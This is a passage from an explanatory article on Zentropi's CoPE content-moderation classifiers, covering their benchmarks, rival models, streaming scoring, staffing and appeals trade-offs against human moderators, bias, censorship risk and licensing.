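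This explains why Zentropi built a test set, but not why outsiders can't have it. In June 2026, Zentropi's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had no public datasets, even though the company describes the page as the place where it releases them. So although anyone can download CoPE-B, nobody outside Zentropi can rerun the company's test.

The published scores also don't measure steerability, the ability that Zentropi stresses most. A steerable model changes its labels when the policy changes. A high F1 under one toxicity policy doesn't show that CoPE would follow a different one equally well. Zentropi promised a separate steerability benchmark in May 2026 but doesn't seem to have published one yet.

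*Case as Judge* (2026) shows what such a test could look like. It includes a benchmark of social media posts that 20 expert moderators labeled under a policy on hostility between men and women. A revision of the policy changes the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. A classifier that was perfect under the old policy and ignored the revision would still be right 80% of the time, so the informative score is accuracy on the 10,000 changed posts. No one appears to have run CoPE on this benchmark.

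Wikimedia may produce the first independent accuracy results. Its load tests measured only speed, and the team that assesses these models has repeatedly lacked suitable labeled data, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE4.12.1 Establish a repeatable framework for establishing a “ground truth”* (2026). The foundation planned a method for building such datasets, starting with one on vandalism in English Wikipedia, and an evaluation of content policy models was under way.

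### Other classifiers

The fixed-taxonomy classifiers came last in Zentropi's 2026 test, with ShieldGemma-9B averaging 0.58 and LlamaGuard4-12B 0.52. This was partly because Zentropi scored them against policies they weren't built to follow. They can do well when a policy is close to their built-in definitions. ShieldGemma scored 0.83 on sexual content, slightly better than CoPE-B. A platform that is happy with a standard definition may not need a steerable model until it wants to change that definition.

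OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a closer rival, also applies whatever policy the developer supplies, but it reasons in writing before it answers. It comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and is free under the same licence as CoPE-B, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The smaller version averaged an F1 score of 0.75 in Zentropi's test, and CoPE-B averaged 0.81. Zentropi didn't test the larger version, which might have done better. On an internal OpenAI test with multiple policies, the larger version got 46.3% right and GPT-5 got 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These percentages aren't comparable with Zentropi's F1 scores.

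Wikimedia has tried both models. Its engineers liked that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gives a rationale and fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, while CoPE-A is slightly too big for one. But they also listed things to try to make gpt-oss-safeguard-20b faster, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. They removed it from their experimental servers soon after they first got CoPE-B running there, without giving a reason in the ticket.

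More models of this kind are appearing. *SingGuard*, for example, accepts custom policies for both text and images.

### Limits and hardware

CoPE has some other limits:

- The Gemma models underneath CoPE support languages other than English, but Zentropi hasn't published any tests of CoPE in them.
- It can't check a claim unless the policy or the content supplies the facts.
- Its yes-or-no answers can't rank violations by severity.
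- Nobody has published a systematic fairness audit. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they hadn't done one, and in May 2026 Zentropi described its bias evaluation as still ongoing. It is unknown whether CoPE flags, say, African American English more often than other dialects under the same policy.

CoPE-A handles up to 8,000 tokens of policy and content combined, and CoPE-B up to 256,000. The larger limit requires more memory, and Wikimedia set its own limit at 16,384 tokens.

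Chakrabarti and colleagues measured CoPE-A's response time at under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-center GPU. CoPE-A can also run on a high-end consumer GPU, and Zentropi later reported the same speed on "a single consumer GPU", which the paper doesn't support. CoPE-B needs a data-center GPU.

### Scoring text while a chatbot writes it

CoPE normally needs the complete text, so by the time it flags a chatbot's answer the user may have read it. The experimental add-on from March 2026, which works with CoPE-A, scores the answer after every token. It is a small statistical model (a logistic regression) that uses CoPE's internal numbers at each token to estimate the probability that the finished text will break the policy. Zentropi trained it on 9,845 examples, marking where each violation began so that the add-on would learn to keep its scores low until then. The scores fluctuate a lot,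 so Zentropi recommends a moving average that gives the newest score a weight of about 0.3. In its demonstration, a 64-token rant about an incompetent coworker, the average first passed 0.5 at token 32, well after the first insult. At the end of a text the add-on has an F1 of 0.859, close to CoPE's own, according to Zentropi's *CoPE Streaming Probe*. Zentropi doesn't say how often it raises false alarms partway through, for example when a chatbot quotes a hateful remark in order to criticise it. The company recommends it only as an early warning, with a separate threshold for each policy.

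## Can it replace human moderators?

CoPE can probably take over much of the routine first review, in which each post is checked against a written rule. People still have to decide what the rules should be, settle hard cases and appeals, and find the model's mistakes. Zentropi doesn't claim otherwise, although its founders criticize human moderation more strongly in their public arguments than in the model's documentation.

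### The case against human moderators

On many platforms, classifiers make rough first decisions, and reviewers and appeals teams catch the mistakes. Willner called that infrastructure "expensive, slow, and increasingly unsustainable" in January 2026. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect tools like CoPE to reduce mass labeling by hand and reviewers' exposure to graphic material.

The argument is older than the product. Willner (2024), in *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*, a talk at Harvard, said that people are simply bad at sorting content. Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, published the text, which gives several reasons:

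- Policy writers have to keep rules to about five or six pages, because most people can't apply a hundred-page document a thousand times a day.
- Moderators read the rules a few times and then work from a rough version in their heads, so they lag behind when the rules change.
- When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, moderators told to remove anything sexually explicit took down photos of people kissing and holding hands.
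- Airbnb's outsourced safety teams kept people for only about nine months on average.

A language model reads the whole policy for every decision and doesn't get bored or quit.

Willner describes twelve Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material. When they sorted material into "report" and "don't report" without conferring, they agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner called this "no consensus", but the number is probably less bad than it sounds. Average agreement between pairs can't fall below 45%, since 30 of the 66 pairs agree even when twelve people split six to six. The 40% therefore probably means that all twelve agreed on 40% of the items. If the items were equally hard, they would agree that often if each person gave the usual answer about 93% of the time (0.93¹² ≈ 0.42). Each person would still depart from the usual answer about 7% of the time,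 which is a serious problem with such material.

Consistency also has a drawback. A labeler that mislabels a joke will probably repeat the mistake every time someone posts it, whereas if one human reviewer misjudges it, the next may not.

It isn't clear how consistently CoPE labels posts when a policy is reworded. Palla and others, cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues, argue that small changes in a prompt's phrasing make general-purpose models inconsistent moderators. Zentropi hasn't published a test of how often paraphrasing a policy changes CoPE's labels, but its advice to re-optimize policies for CoPE-B suggests that wording still matters. Chakrabarti and colleagues also cite research that found that even fine-tuned models can disagree about a post because of an arbitrary factor such as the random seed used in training. A platform can keep its labels stable by freezing the policy text and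 the model version, but it would also keep any arbitrary mistakes.

### Which jobs change

| Job | What Zentropi does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing policy | Drafts text and suggests edits | Decide what to allow |
| Labeling examples | Makes retraining for each policy unnecessary | Label a golden dataset and keep it current |
| Routine first review | Labels every post | Choose thresholds and actions |
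| Hard cases | Gives some of them uncertain scores | Decide them |
| Appeals | Supplies a label but no reasons | Consider context and explain the outcome |
| Audits | Calculates scores on labeled examples | Label fresh samples and look for patterns in the errors |

CoPE is best suited to the most mechanical of these jobs. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. The platforms write rules that require as little personal judgment as possible, and carefully examine only a tiny fraction of posts. A model is a plausible substitute for a reviewer who is only allowed to check posts against a list of rules.

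The main gain for policy writers is speed. In Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Willner says policy writers can test a change instantly, without waiting for outsourced moderators to catch up. He expects writing clear policies to become the new bottleneck, and acknowledges that a model may not be able to apply a standard like "this feels creepy".

Some of the saved labor will therefore reappear elsewhere. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Automoderator, Reddit's rule-based moderation bot. The study argued that automation moves human work around without eliminating it. People still have to monitor the system, review appeals, explain decisions and adjust policies. A platform may not want to pay for this work, because moderation brings in no direct revenue. It could easily cut its reviewers when it adopts a cheap labeler and never hire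 anyone to audit it.

In the CoPE-B model card, Zentropi discourages "zero shot use without human review for high-stakes moderation decisions" and asks users to maintain human oversight and audit the labels regularly. "Zero-shot" usually means giving a model a task without examples of it. Zentropi doesn't say whether the warning still applies after a team has tuned its policy on a golden dataset, or which decisions are high-stakes, though banning someone or reporting them to the police would presumably count.

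### Sending uncertain posts to people

Coop can divide posts between a labeler and human reviewers, using two kinds of rule described in ROOST's *Automated Routing & Enforcement*. Proactive rules run on every submitted item and either act on it or send it to manual review. Routing rules then assign the items sent to review to a queue of human reviewers.

A score near 0.5 means the model is uncertain, according to ROOST, so a team could write two proactive rules:

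1. If the score is above 0.95, remove the post.
2. If the score is between 0.3 and 0.95, send the post to manual review.

The second rule needs its upper limit because Coop carries out every proactive rule that matches. Without it, Coop would remove a post that scored 0.98 and also put it in the review queue.

ROOST recommends pairing fast classifiers like CoPE with slower, more deliberative models for harder cases. Sending uncertain posts to those models first could further reduce the number that people have to review.

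The arrangement works badly when the model is confidently wrong. A forum that bans self-promotion would never find the new-blog post from Wikimedia's test in its uncertain queue. CoPE-B's higher confidence probably shortens the queue, and would do so even if CoPE-B made as many mistakes as CoPE-A. A team therefore needs to check random samples of both the posts it removed and the posts it left alone.

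A labeler's mistakes can also add up against a user. Coop can keep a strike score for each person. In ROOST's example, a serious violation adds 3 points, a score of 10 temporarily restricts posting, and a score of 20 leads to a ban. Suppose a labeler wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts, and each removal adds 3 points. Someone who writes 100 harmless posts before their strikes expire would reach a score of 15 on average and be temporarily restricted from posting. Real errors aren't spread evenly, so a user whose slang the labeler often misclassifies could reach 20 much sooner. Coop lets teams choose which actions count as strikes, so they could leave out automatic removals. They could also send users to a reviewer at a low score, as ROOST's example does at 5.

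### How many reviewers would a platform need?

An invented example shows how the rarity of violations affects staffing. Suppose a platform receives one million posts a day and 1% of them break a policy. The labeler catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts.

- It correctly flags 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000 posts.
- It wrongly flags 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500 posts.
- Its precision is 9,000 / 58,500 ≈ 15%.

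If the platform removed everything the labeler flagged, it would delete more than five harmless posts for every violation. If people checked the flags instead, and each reviewer handled 1,000 posts a day, the platform would need 59 reviewers, compared with 1,000 to read every post.

A higher threshold reduces the work but misses more violations. The recall and false-positive rates in this table are also invented:

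| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Violations missed | Reviewers to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 | 59 |
| Middle | 70% | 0.5% | 7,000 | 4,950 | 59% | 3,000 | 12 |
| High | 40% | 0.02% | 4,000 | 198 | 95% | 6,000 | 5 |

The platform could automatically remove posts above the high threshold and have people check those between the middle and high thresholds. Eight reviewers would then have 7,752 posts a day to check. This setup would remove 198 harmless posts before anyone looks at them and miss 3,000 violations.

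If the platform had people check everything down to the low threshold, it would need 55 reviewers and would miss only 1,000 violations. The extra 47 people would read about 23 posts for each additional violation they found. This might be worth it for credible threats of violence, but probably not for mild insults.

The example also complicates the claim about graphic material, because the labeler reduces total exposure but concentrates it among the few moderators who remain. Eight reviewers together see 3,000 violating posts a day, far fewer than the 10,000 people would see by reading everything. But violations make up 39% of the queue, so each reviewer sees nearly 400 a day, compared with 10 in a thousand random posts. According to ROOST's *User Guide*, Coop's review console has wellness features for moderators, which would matter more in a queue like this.

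Zentropi doesn't publish CoPE's false-positive rates or show how recall changes with the threshold, so a buyer can't replace the invented rates with the company's figures. To measure them on its own platform's posts, the buyer would need a large random sample, because if 1% of posts violate the policy, a thousand posts would contain only about ten violations.

### Appeals without reasons

In his 2024 talk, Willner called the decisions of conventional classifiers "meaningless". He said they show only that a post resembles earlier violations, so the user has no argument to dispute. He thought language models would do better because they could cite the relevant clause of a policy, and he described a case in which a model's reasoning had changed his mind, according to Iyer.

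CoPE doesn't have this advantage. The platform can show users the policy CoPE applied, but someone accused of breaking a harassment policy with eight criteria still has to guess which one their post met. A platform could narrow this down by building a labeler for each criterion. It could also ask a reasoning model for an explanation, but that model may read the policy differently, so its explanation may not be why CoPE flagged the post.

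Human moderators often can't explain their decisions either. Willner pointed out that someone who made a thousand decisions yesterday almost certainly can't remember the reason for a particular one. But a platform can require its reviewers to select a policy clause when they make each decision, and CoPE has no equivalent.

Running the labeler again would do little as an appeal, since the same model would normally give the same post the same label. Appeals often depend on facts outside the post. Willner asked his audience what it means to call someone an elephant, which could be a remark about their age, weight, wisdom or support for the Republican Party, and only the people in the conversation know which. An appeals reviewer can read the rest of the thread or ask the user, while CoPE has only the text that the platform sends it.

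### Is accuracy enough?

Willner argued in the same talk that people spend too much time debating platforms' values and too little on classification. His example was Facebook's dispute over breastfeeding photos around 2010. He thought it fairly obvious that mothers should be able to post them, and said the hard part was getting a moderation system to consistently distinguish them from other nudity. If most moderation failures are like this one, a better labeler would fix many of them.

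Other failures come from the rule itself, or from who gets to write it. A ban on criticizing a platform's owner would be unfair even if a labeler enforced it with a perfect F1 score. The legal scholar Tao Huang argues that accuracy is too narrow a measure of legitimate moderation. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Tarleton Gillespie doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively.

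Chakrabarti and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their approach makes questions about what to permit more prominent, because platforms can no longer use technical limits as an excuse. They also hope to build a feedback loop that includes users' appeals. For now, users have a say in the rules only if the platform gives them one.

Human rights groups have raised similar concerns about language models in general. In Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, the main writer of a 2025 report by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law complained of "a lot of hype". In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The paper lists potential benefits, including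 fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, less psychological harm to reviewers and better moderation in languages with few resources, as well as risks, such as bias, hallucination, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and failures during crises.

Not all of this applies to CoPE. It doesn't write explanations, so it can't hallucinate them, but it also can't provide the better explanations. The hoped-for gains in other languages are untested.

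Bias is harder to rule out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that AI moderation, like other moderation, often disproportionately harms marginalized groups, although it agrees that automation can spare human moderators some awful work. For example, CoPE can follow a rule that permits reclaimed slurs, but a short post often doesn't reveal whether its author belongs to the group the slur targets. A human reviewer with access to the author's profile has a better chance of telling, though Willner used the same example in 2024 to show how hard moderation is for people. A platform could check for bias by comparing how often different groups win their appeals.

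### Censorship and the licence

A government could use CoPE to censor political speech. It could replace a policy against threats with one against criticism of the president and enforce it the same day, without labeling examples for a new classifier. If protesters adopted a new slogan, a censor could add it to the policy within minutes.

Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that CoPE could make censorship more effective. They cite a 2023 Freedom House count of at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavored political, social or religious speech. They also mention that Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, already uses such tools to find unwanted content.

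As a safeguard, they suggested licences that explicitly prohibit mass surveillance and protect users' privacy. Anyone who passed the model on would have to keep these terms, and the licensor could restrict access if someone broke them. CoPE-A came out under an OpenRAIL licence, and Zentropi lists surveillance among its prohibited uses.

Five months after the paper came out, Zentropi released the text-only CoPE-B under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions. Zentropi now only discourages surveillance, and it acknowledges that the licence permits broad use. The company says it chose Apache so that all AI-powered platforms could have access, and it invites researchers to work on the risks of misuse. It doesn't explain in the model card why it gave up the kind of restrictions its founders had recommended. It has kept more control over the multimodal version, and applicants must say how they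 plan to use it.

The licence change probably matters less for governments than for companies. A state censor is unlikely to obey a licence and could use another open model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Chakrabarti and colleagues admit that such terms are hard to enforce. But the old terms might have led a software firm in a country with working courts to refuse a surveillance contract, and they don't apply to CoPE-B. Even the proposed terms may not have prevented censorship, because a government can delete political posts without tracking the people who wrote them.

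The features that would help a censor also help small communities. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that subreddits, Discord servers and Bluesky groups will use models like CoPE to enforce their own standards when they might otherwise have to adopt a large platform's. A forum for recovering addicts could allow frank talk about drug use but ban offers to sell drugs, without training a classifier. CoPE's Apache 2.0 license makes this easier by letting communities adapt and share the model with few conditions.

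There is little public evidence that small communities are doing this yet. Wikimedia comes closest, because volunteers write many of Wikipedia's rules, but it has engineers and servers that a typical forum lacks. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they can't predict whether this will lead to more diverse speech or new kinds of abuse. Much depends on who controls the policy text within each community. A moderator could quietly add a rule against criticizing moderators. Unless the community published its policies and every change to them, members would see only that their posts kept disappearing.
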